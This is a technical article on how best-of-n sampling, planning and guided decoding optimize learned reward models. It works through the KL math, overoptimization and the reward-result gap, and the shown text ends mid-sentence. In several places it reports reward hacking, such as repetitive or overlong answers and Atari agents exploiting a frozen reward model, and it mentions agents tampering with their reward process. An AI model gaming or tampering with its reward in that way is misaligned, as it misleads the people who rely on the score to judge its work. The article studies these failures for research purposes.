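# Planning, search and best-of-n sampling as ways to optimize a learned reward model

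## Reward models and the gap between the score and the behavior

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behavior in place of a human judge. Developers use one when a task has no natural score. A board game ends in a win or a loss, but no such simple result shows whether a language model has summarized a contract well, and people cannot grade every output the system produces during training. Instead, they grade a sample, usually by comparing outputs in pairs, and developers train the reward model, a neural network, to predict those judgments.

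A reward model's scores can shape a system's behavior through training or search. Training is the usual method, and it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the system until its outputs tend to score well. In search, the system generates several candidates at the moment of decision, the reward model scores them, and the system returns or carries out the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling searches over complete answers, guided decoding over unfinished ones, and planning over sequences of actions whose consequences a second learned model predicts. A trained system may not do what its reward model scores highest. Search is appealing because it uses the scores directly to choose, but the scores are sometimes wrong.

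### From comparisons to a trained policy

The policy, the system that acts, maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and the simplest treatment counts the whole answer as one action. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ then gives the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so the same prompt can produce a different answer on each draw.

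Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, describe how a reward model usually comes about. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into scores, assumes that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

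$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

When one answer scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that annotators prefer it is 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises that to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices annotators made. Since the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, and a single score of 0.8 means little on its own. Designers care about the true reward, but they cannot observe it directly. Experimenters who want to measure it need a substitute, such as the points in a video game or the scores from a larger reward model that they treat as correct.

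Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The policy draws answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The most common choice of algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each single update small. Many small updates can still carry a policy a long way, though, and it may end up producing answers unlike any that the annotators compared, where nobody has checked the scores. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for distance from the starting point:

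$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base policy, meaning the policy before any optimization against the reward model, and $\tau$ sets how much the distance costs.

The distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, measured in nats. Researchers estimate it by drawing many answers from the new policy, dividing each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. Two identical policies are zero nats apart, and the divergence grows when the new policy often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave 30 percent of the time, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.3)$, or about 1.2 nats. If the old policy gave that answer one time in a thousand, the divergence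 would be about 6.9 nats. Researchers monitor the divergence closely during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The penalty is mainly meant to limit overoptimization, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Search can also cause overoptimization. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it in 2023 with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. A related term, reward hacking, refers to behavior that earns a high score through a fault in the reward rather than through quality. Liu and colleagues mention language model answers that are repetitive, too long or exaggerated in style, which score well but which people dislike.

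Overoptimization is a pattern in two curves and reward hacking is a kind of behavior, so the terms are worth keeping separate, though some papers, including *InfoRM* (2024), treat them as synonyms. For example, a reward model that slightly overrates mediocre answers can cause overoptimization without producing any behavior one would call a hack.

### The reward-result gap

Even with a perfect reward model, a trained policy could behave badly, because training does not always find the behavior that scores best. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda mostly from DeepMind, calls this problem the reward-result gap.

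The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the trained agent seems to be optimizing. That second function is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes behavior as input and returns a reward function that would explain it. For example, if the reward model scores a cleaning robot for clean floors, but the best explanation of the robot's behavior is a reward for staying close to its charger, the gap is large.

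The definition depends heavily on the word "perfect". Leike and colleagues point out elsewhere in the agenda that behavior does not uniquely determine a reward function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, because every policy is optimal under it. So the definition specifies what the gap is but provides no way to measure it.

*IR$^3$* (2026) approximately reconstructs the reward that a trained language model seems to optimize, then tests the reconstruction by training a fresh policy on it. This test is needed because a reconstructed reward can match the original on average and still differ where it most affects training. The fresh policies recovered 96 to 99 percent of the improvement from the original training. That is good evidence that the reconstruction is usable, although two different reward functions could produce the same behavior and both pass the test.

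Most of the causes that Leike and colleagues list are common problems in reinforcement learning. Rewards may be too sparse. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that never reaches the end by luck has nothing to learn from. Rewards may also be of the wrong order of magnitude. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) renormalized the reward model every 100,000 steps because their agents were so sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Bad training settings may also cause learning to stall.

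The agent may also explore too little. Even provably Bayes-optimal agents can fail to reach the best policy if they never try the actions that would reveal it. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar failure in the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents that learned from comparisons alone, without human demonstrations, made no progress. Part of that failure came from the reward model, because an agent that sees little of the game gives its annotators little to compare.

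Poor shaping is another problem that can be classified both ways. Shaping adds intermediate rewards that lead the agent toward the goal. Some annotators in the Atari study tried this by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating some fruitless behavior. Leike and colleagues count bad shaping as a cause of the reward-result gap, while Ibarz and colleagues describe the same problem as a misaligned reward model. Both descriptions seem fair, because the annotators taught the reward model the wrong scores and the agent may also have failed to reach the best score available.

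The remaining causes concern robustness. A policy that does well throughout training may later face a changed environment, or inputs that an adversary designed to mislead it. It may then fail to produce the right behavior even though the reward model still scores that behavior highest.

### Two ways to lose reward

The definition compares two functions, so it does not measure how much the gap worsens the behavior. A small example illustrates that effect, using one prompt with three possible answers and a trained policy that gives each answer with the probability shown.

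| Answer | True reward | Score | Policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Perfect optimization of the score always returns B, for a true reward of 0.6. The policy earns $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.46$ on average. The best answer is worth 0.9, so the policy falls short by 0.44, and the shortfall has two parts. If $u$ is the true reward, $y^*$ the truly best answer and $\hat{y}$ the answer with the highest score, then

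$$u(y^*) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[u] = \underbrace{u(y^*) - u(\hat{y})}_{\text{reward-model error: } 0.30} + \underbrace{u(\hat{y}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[u]}_{\text{reward-result gap: } 0.14}$$

The 0.30 is lost because the reward model ranks B above A, so better optimization can't recover it. The 0.14 is lost because the policy often gives answers other than the top-scoring one. A method that scored all three answers and chose the highest would recover it.

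Even here, however, optimizing the reward fully does not give the best result. If we start from the policy in the table and optimize it under the KL penalty, the optimal policy for a given $\tau$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller $\tau$ therefore means harder optimization.

| $\tau$ | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average true reward |
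|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Toward 0 (always B) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The score keeps rising with more optimization, while the true reward rises and then drops. This is a small example of overoptimization. Early optimization mostly removes C, which is bad and which the reward model correctly scores low. Once C is gone, further optimization can only move probability from A to B, which lowers the true reward because the reward model wrongly ranks B above A.

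If C scored 0.9 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changed, perfect optimization would return C every time and earn 0.2, less than half of what the policy earned. Reward-model error would then account for a loss of 0.70, and the term for the gap would turn negative, at −0.26. The policy would do better because it failed to follow the score, so closing the gap helps only to the extent that the reward model is right.

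One would notice that error before optimizing, since the policy gives answer C half of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example where the error is harder to notice. The base policy gives two decent answers 49 percent of the time each, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6, and a bad answer worth 0.4 only 2 percent of the time. The reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature, and the bad answer has enough of that feature to get the highest reward. The reward looks informative on the base policy's usual output because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the bad one rarely appears. The base policy averages about 0.74 in true quality, but a perfect optimizer of the reward always picks the bad answer and gets 0.4.

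### A frozen reward model in Atari games

Atari games suit an experiment on this question because the game's own points can serve as the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues hid the points from their agents, which learned from expert demonstrations and from comparisons between clips of play less than two seconds long. In most runs, a program with access to the points made the comparisons, which removed human error. Normally the reward model kept training alongside the agent, using new comparisons collected as the agent's play changed. For one test, though, the researchers froze the finished reward model from their most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

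The new agent, trained with a finished reward model, did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had kept learning, though a finished model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues plot one training run for each of those three games, and in each the reward model's score climbs while the game score collapses.

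This is a bad failure, but not a reward-result gap. Ibarz and colleagues note that, with simulated comparisons, poor play can occur either because the reward model does not fit its data or because the agent does not succeed in maximizing the reward model. The second cause is the gap, and it is hard to reconcile with a steeply rising score. But the reward model had not fitted its data badly either. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned and true reward agreed reasonably well in most games after successful training, and Leike and colleagues, who reproduce the comparison, name Hero as one of the games with good agreement. Most likely, the new agent reached parts of the game where the agreement no longer held. A search method using the same frozen reward model could have found the same loopholes.

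Updating the reward model with new feedback helped, because annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common in the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. With ongoing feedback, performance still dropped temporarily at times while the reward model's score rose, especially when the comparisons contained errors.

### What Leike and colleagues claim for planning

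The agenda that defines the reward-result gap also recommends planning. Leike and colleagues discuss it as part of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to look ahead, with the reward model scoring the outcomes it foresees. They list four advantages, none of which is closing the gap: the agent can discover unacceptable outcomes before it causes them, ask people about events that have not happened yet, adapt faster when the reward model changes, and lose its incentive to tamper with the process that computes its reward. These advantages depend on the reward model being accurate about situations the agent has never visited, which is where the frozen Atari models seem to have failed.

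An overview in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* confirms this reading. It pairs each proposed approach with the challenges it should address, and it pairs model-based reinforcement learning only with reward hacking and unacceptable outcomes. It pairs the reward-result gap with adversarial training, better uncertainty estimates, and inductive bias, meaning the built-in tendencies that govern how a network generalizes. Even the pairing with reward hacking is more limited than it may seem, because the fourth advantage concerns tampering, where the agent interferes with the reward process. If the reward model overrates an outcome without any tampering, an agent that plans with it will still steer toward that outcome.

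Planning and best-of-n sampling may still help close the gap. Several of its causes, such as stalled training or badly scaled rewards, harm the policy while it is learning. A system that compares candidates by score at decision time depends less on how well that learning went. But search can only choose among the candidates it considers, and a policy that never explored may never propose the good one. A learned model of the environment can also go wrong in training.

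Best-of-n sampling seems to have no clear first source. The earliest reference that Liu and colleagues cite for it dates from 2020. They describe it as a way to improve outputs without retraining the policy, and they warn that it can make reward hacking worse.

The search methods differ in what they search over. Best-of-n sampling selects among complete answers, while guided decoding and tree search operate on unfinished ones. Planning extends the search to future events in an environment. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026), a study of planning in a driving simulator, describes planning as rolling out imagined futures and scoring candidate action sequences.

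| Searches over | Method | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | Best-of-n sampling | Each finished answer |
| Parts of answers | Guided decoding and tree search | Each partial answer or step, often through an estimate of the final score |
| Action sequences | Planning with a learned model of the environment | The predicted consequences of each sequence |

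## Best-of-n sampling: the procedure and its mathematics

Best-of-n sampling needs only a base policy that can give different answers to the same prompt and a reward model that can score them. For each prompt, the system takes three steps:

1. It draws $n$ answers from the base policy, independently of one another.
2. It scores every answer with the reward model.
3. It returns the answer with the highest score and discards the others.

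Best-of-n sampling leaves the base policy unchanged. If developers replace the reward model, the change takes effect at the next prompt, without a new training run. In a 2022 post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI also calls it rejection sampling or reranking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, uses "rejection sampling" for a training method in which developers generate answers, score them and fine-tune the policy on the best ones.

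### How selection changes the probabilities

Together, the three steps define a new policy, because they return each possible answer with some probability. That probability has a simple formula if scores are continuous, so that ties essentially never happen. Let $F(y)$ be the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. For example, an answer with $F(y) = 0.9$ is at the 90th percentile.

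For the system to return $y$, one of the $n$ draws must be $y$ and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. Any of the $n$ draws could be the one that produces $y$, and each of the others scores lower with probability $F(y)$. Therefore

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Selection multiplies each answer's base probability by $n F(y)^{n-1}$. The table gives this multiplier for two values of $n$.

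| Answer's percentile under the base policy | Multiplier, $n = 4$ | Multiplier, $n = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.004 | practically 0 |
| 50th | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 90th | 2.9 | 0.08 |
| 99th | 3.9 | 34 |
| Top | 4 | 64 |

With four draws, best-of-n sampling is half as likely to return a median-scoring answer as a single draw is. With 64 draws, it almost never returns one, and even an answer at the 90th percentile becomes less likely than with a single draw, because the other 63 draws usually include a higher-scoring answer.

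The multiplier depends only on an answer's rank, so multiplying every score by ten would not change which answers best-of-n returns. Best-of-n therefore avoids the sensitivity to reward scale that affected the agents in the Atari study.

Since $F(y)$ is at most 1, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of $n$. If the base policy produces an answer once in a million samples, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, however high its score. This limits how often best-of-$n$ returns a rare answer that exploits the reward model. The limit also holds when answers repeat, because the chance that $y$ appears among the $n$ draws is at most $n$ times its base probability.

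### How far selection moves the policy

The KL divergence from the base policy is the average logarithm of the multiplier, taken over the answers that best-of-n returns. For a given answer, that logarithm is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln F(y)$. The percentile of a random base answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the percentile of the returned answer is the largest of $n$ such random numbers. Its logarithm averages

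$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \; du = -\frac{1}{n}$$

and substituting this gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring one base answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

For large $n$, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is about $\ln n - 1$ nats. OpenAI explains that best-of-n does something like taking the top $1/n$ of the distribution, and a policy that always answered from that top slice would be exactly $\ln n$ nats from the base policy. Best-of-n is about one nat closer because about 37 percent of the time none of the $n$ draws lands in the top slice, and the system returns something from below it.

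The last column of the table follows from a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw $n+1$ answers from the base policy, give $n$ to best-of-n and keep one as the rival. Each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to be the highest-scoring, so the rival wins with probability $1/(n+1)$ and best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$.

This is a win rate on the reward model's own score, and it is a poor measure of how much better the answers are. It counts narrow and wide wins equally, and the reward model may be wrong about which answer is better. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained language models to answer questions using a text-based web browser. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from the same model 68 percent of the time, while the formula gives a win rate of 98.5 percent on the reward model's score. Some of that shortfall would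 remain even with a perfect reward model, since under the Bradley–Terry model people often pick the worse of two answers that are close in quality.

### When the base policy repeats itself

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula is only an upper bound for a language model, though many papers have treated it as exact. A language model's possible answers are discrete, so the same answer can come up more than once in $n$ draws, and these repeats do not move the policy any further.

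To handle this case they derive the exact probability of each answer, assuming that different answers have different scores. Best-of-n returns $y$ when all $n$ draws score at or below $y$ but do not all score strictly below it. If $F^-(y)$ is the probability that a base answer scores strictly below $y$, then

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Their simplest example is a coin flip. The base policy gives a good answer half of the time and a bad answer otherwise, so best-of-n gives the bad one only when all $n$ draws are bad, with probability $1/2^n$. As $n$ grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the good answer, which is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the base. The formula, however, gives 3.17 nats at $n = 64$ and keeps growing with $n$. Repeated answers also lower the win rate because they tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate in this example never exceeds 75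 percent, so $n/(n+1)$ is also only an upper bound on the win rate.

The KL formula's error depends on how likely individual answers are. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a base probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 64$ and answers no likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition, since a policy rarely generates the same several paragraphs twice.

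The formula overestimates the divergence for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at $n$ of about 20. In general, if the top-scoring answer has base probability $\varepsilon$, the true divergence levels off at $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while the formula keeps rising with $\ln n$.

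The divergence can also level off for a while and then rise again. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with five possible answers, where the highest-scoring one had a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four shared the rest equally. The divergence stayed nearly flat until $n$ reached about 10,000, when the rare answer began to turn up. Someone who stopped at $n = 1{,}000$ would see no sign of the later rise.

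To replace the formula, they propose an estimate that uses the base policy's probability for the answer that best-of-n returned. The estimate never exceeds the old formula, and it closely followed the exact divergence in their examples. They conjecture that on average it is still an upper bound on the divergence. They haven't proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with it.

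Researchers usually compare optimization methods by plotting reward against KL divergence from the base policy. The old formula can overstate this divergence for best-of-n but never understates it, so best-of-n gets at least as much reward per nat as plots using that formula show.

### Testing every n with one pool of answers

The KL formula gives the amount of optimization, but experimenters also need to know how the true reward changes as $n$ grows. The obvious method, running best-of-n many times and averaging the true reward of the answers it returns, is wasteful because each run at $n = 64$ takes 64 answers and yields only one measurement. A single run at every $n$ from 1 to 64 would take 2,080 answers.

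Nakano and colleagues instead draw one pool of $N$ answers for each question and use it for every $n$ up to $N$. They consider all the subsets of size $n$ that the pool contains, find the answer that best-of-n would have returned from each, and average the true rewards of those answers. Nobody has to go through the subsets one at a time. If $S_1, \dots, S_N$ are the answers in order from lowest to highest score, then $S_i$ wins exactly those subsets whose other $n-1$ members come from the $i-1$ answers below it. The estimate is

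$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}} \, u(S_i)$$

where $u$ is the true reward or whatever stands in for it. With a pool of four answers, the weights are as follows.

| | $S_1$ (lowest score) | $S_2$ | $S_3$ | $S_4$ (highest score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 1$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $n = 2$ | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| $n = 3$ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| $n = 4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

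In the row for $n = 2$, the four answers form six pairs. Best-of-$n$ selects $S_4$ from the three pairs that contain it, $S_3$ from its pairs with $S_1$ and $S_2$, and $S_2$ only from its pair with $S_1$.

Suppose the true rewards of the four answers, in the same order, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so the reward model has wrongly ranked the best answer second. The estimates for $n = 1$ to 4 are then 0.55, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.60. Four answers are enough to produce a whole curve, including the fall at the end. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but a single pool gives a noisy one, which at $n = 4$ depends on only one answer. Experimenters therefore average over many questions.

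*WebGPT* used a second reward model, called the validation model, in place of the true reward and trained it on a separate part of the comparison data. The original reward model's scores were unsuitable because selection favors answers that the model happens to overrate, which makes the scores of the selected answers too high. The validation model predicted human preferences well up to $n = 64$. Nakano and colleagues expected its scores to become too high as well at large enough $n$, since two models trained on similar data are likely to share some mistakes.

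### Comparison with the KL-optimal policy

Best-of-n moves the policy a certain distance and gains a certain amount of score. One can ask whether another policy at the same distance would have gained more. The policy with the highest possible average score at a given KL divergence is the one that solves the KL-penalized objective from reinforcement learning:

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z}$$

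Computing the rescaling constant $Z$ exactly requires scoring every answer the base policy might give, so nobody samples directly from the rescaled policy for long answers. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is an attempt to approximate the rescaled policy.

We can write the best-of-n multiplier as $n\,e^{(n-1)\ln F(y)}$, which has the same form as $e^{r/\tau}$. With continuous scores, best-of-n is therefore exactly the KL-optimal policy with $\tau = 1/(n-1)$ when the reward is $\ln F(y)$, the logarithm of the answer's percentile, instead of the score itself.

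For high-ranking answers, the logarithm of the percentile changes by almost the same amount as the percentile itself, and the average percentile of a policy's answers is its win rate against the base. So best-of-n should come close to the best win rate achievable at its KL divergence from the base. Beirami and colleagues checked this with a toy language model that had three possible answers. The two policies gave those answers with visibly different probabilities, but their curves of win rate against KL divergence were almost identical.

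If the size of a score difference carries information, however, best-of-n discards it. For example, answers A, B and C in the discussion of the reward-result gap had scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3 and true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. In that example, best-of-4 and a KL-optimal policy with $\tau \approx 0.15$ both have a KL divergence of 0.56 nats from the original policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | Average true reward |
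|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| KL-optimal | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The average scores are almost equal, but the KL-optimal policy earns more true reward because it returns A more often. B scores only slightly higher than A, so the KL-optimal policy favors B only slightly. Best-of-4 depends only on the order of the scores, which is wrong here. If the true rewards of A and B were swapped, best-of-4 would earn slightly more, so the example does not show that either policy is better in general. With the original rewards, raising $n$ does not help, since best-of-64 returns B almost every time and earns 0.60.

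Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most $n$. The KL-optimal policy has no such limit, so an answer with an extreme score can take most of the probability even if the base policy hardly ever gave it. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that when very large reward-model errors are common enough, a policy can score arbitrarily well under a KL penalty with no gain in true reward.

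### Costs and limits

Best-of-$n$ sampling requires $n$ generations and $n$ scorings for every query, whereas a developer runs reinforcement learning once. The generations can run in parallel, so the user need not wait $n$ times as long, but the total computation stays the same.

The divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, so each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per query to reach the same divergence. OpenAI concludes that best-of-n suits small amounts of optimization, where it gets more reward per nat than reinforcement learning does.

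A developer with a fixed compute budget per query also has to choose between sampling more answers and using a larger model. Nakano and colleagues varied both model size and $n$ and found that, at most budgets, some sampling was efficient but too much was not. The efficient combinations they chose for their main evaluations were 4 answers from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from one with 175 billion. Judging by these figures, a huge $n$ is an inefficient way to make up for a small model.

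Rewind-and-repeat is a variant in which the system draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a set threshold. If a base answer reaches the threshold with probability $w$, the system needs $1/w$ draws on average, diverges from the base policy by $\ln(1/w)$ nats and wins against a single base answer with probability $1 - w/2$. With a threshold that one answer in 64 reaches, it averages 64 draws, diverges by 4.16 nats and wins 99.2 percent of the time. Best-of-64 diverges by 3.17 nats and wins 98.5 percent of the time. Rewind-and-repeat thus scores higher with the same average computation but moves further from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues leave open how best to combine the two methods. With a fixed threshold, the system may also keep drawing for a very long time on a hard prompt.

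Best-of-n sampling can only return answers that the base policy generates, so it depends on coverage, the probability that the base policy assigns to good answers. If good answers have a total probability of $p$, at least one of them appears among $n$ draws with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. For $p = 1/1000$, that is 6 percent with 64 draws and 63 percent with 1,000. If $p$ is zero, the highest-scoring candidate is still a bad answer, and its rank above the others gives no sign that good answers are missing. Part of the reward-result gap can therefore remain at any practical $n$.

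### Use in current systems

Developers have published strong results with such methods, mostly as benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8 percent on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. This result used computation equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. The scoring model kept improving the result beyond the point where majority voting, which returns the most common answer, stopped helping. Anthropic noted that the deployed model did not offer this kind of sampling.

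Later in 2025, Anthropic's announcement of *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported two results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Single attempts solved 77.2 percent. The score rose to 82.0 percent when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke tests visible in the repository, and had an internal scoring model pick the best of the rest. The tests are a more reliable filter than a learned score, because a patch that fails a test has demonstrably broken something. Anthropic did not report the effects of the tests and the scoring model separately, so the 4.8-point gain reflects both.

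The best 2026 evidence on whether commercial products use best-of-n concerns OpenAI's Pro models, and it is ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro, which is available through the company's API, as the same model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses parallel computation when answering. That is consistent with best-of-n, but also with majority voting or merging several drafts into one.

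The same uncertainty applies to the successor models. In July 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's genomics paper accidentally reveals a Pro lineup it hasn't announced yet* compared Pro runs of three GPT-5.6 models with standard runs at the highest reasoning setting, on 129 genomics tasks. With Pro, scores rose from 16.5 to 23.6 percent for Luna, the weakest model, from 23.3 to 28.5 percent for Terra, and from 28.7 to 31.5 percent for Sol, the strongest. OpenAI's paper gave no token counts for the Pro runs, so outsiders cannot work out how much extra computation produced those gains.

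## Searching within an answer: guided decoding and tree search

Best-of-n sampling scores an answer only after the base policy has finished it. If the second line of a solution has a mistake, the system still generates the remaining lines before it can reject the answer. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base policy gets each one right half the time. Only one complete solution in 1,024 is right, so the system writes about 10,000 steps for every correct solution. If it could check each step as soon as it was written and redraw the bad ones, it would need about 20 steps.

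Guided decoding and tree search are meant to capture this saving by scoring answers while the policy is still generating them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the saving can grow exponentially with the length of the answer if the scores of unfinished answers are accurate, but accurate scores are hard to get.

### What the score of an unfinished answer predicts

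The easiest approach is to score the unfinished answer with an ordinary reward model. But that model learned from comparisons of complete answers, and its training does not determine how it should score a fragment. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can fit such comparisons and still give fragments arbitrary scores. In their example, the reward model returns zero for every fragment and a sensible score for the full answer. Its guidance would not affect the choice of any token (a word or piece of a word) before the last one.

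To fix this, they also train the reward model on partial answers. They cut both answers in each comparison to the same length and label the beginning of the preferred answer as the better one. With enough data, the difference between the scores of two beginnings then predicts which one leads to the answer that annotators prefer. The labels are noisy, because an answer that lost the comparison may have gone wrong only near its end.

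A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. Human annotators can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper method that needs only the correct final answers. A language model completes the solution several times from the step in question, and the developers count how many completions end correctly. If 4 out of 16 do, the step's "soft" label is 0.25, and its "hard" label is 1 because at least one completion succeeded.

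The soft label is a value function, which estimates the expected final score if a given policy finishes the answer. This is different from whether the step is correct. A correct step has a low value if the policy rarely reaches a good answer from there, and a mistaken step can have a high value if the policy usually notices the mistake and recovers.

| Score | Learned from | What it predicts for a fragment |
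|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Comparisons of complete answers | Nothing that the training determines |
| Process reward model with human labels | Judgments of single steps | Whether the step is correct |
| Value function | Completions sampled from the fragment | The final score to expect |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose a label between soft and hard. The label is $\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}]$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct completion and 0 otherwise, and the expectation is over the base policy's completions. With 4 correct completions out of 16 and $\eta = 2$, the label is 0.48. It approaches 0.25 as $\eta$ shrinks toward zero and 1 as $\eta$ grows.

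Step-level training can help even when the system searches only over complete answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues in which a process reward model chose among complete solutions with 78.2 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for majority voting.

### Guiding each token

Token-level guidance repeats a short cycle until the answer is complete:

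1. The base policy gives a probability for each possible next token.
2. The system appends each of the likeliest tokens to the text so far and scores the result.
3. It multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.
4. It draws a token from the new probabilities, or takes the likeliest one, and adds it to the text.

In symbols, if $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $v$ is a candidate token,

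$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \; e^{\,s(x,\, y_{<t} v)/\tau}$$

where $s$ is the score of the unfinished answer. Papers on guided decoding usually write $\beta$ for $\tau$ and call $1/\beta$ the reward strength. The table shows how the strength affects three candidate tokens.

| Token | Score | Base probability | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
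| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model for the scores. It scores the 10 likeliest tokens at each position, so every token of the answer requires 10 reward-model evaluations. The method was tested on prompts from a dataset of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful and harmless reply. Compared with always taking the base policy's likeliest token, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 percent. That figure does not show that the answers improved, because the same reward model was used to guide them and to measure the gain. A separate comparison on 300 prompts gives better evidence. With GPT-4 as judge, ARGS won or tied 64.33 percent of the time. So fragment scores can be useful in practice, even though in theory they could be arbitrary.

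With the right score, token-level guidance samples exactly from the KL-optimal policy, which is otherwise out of reach for long answers. That score is

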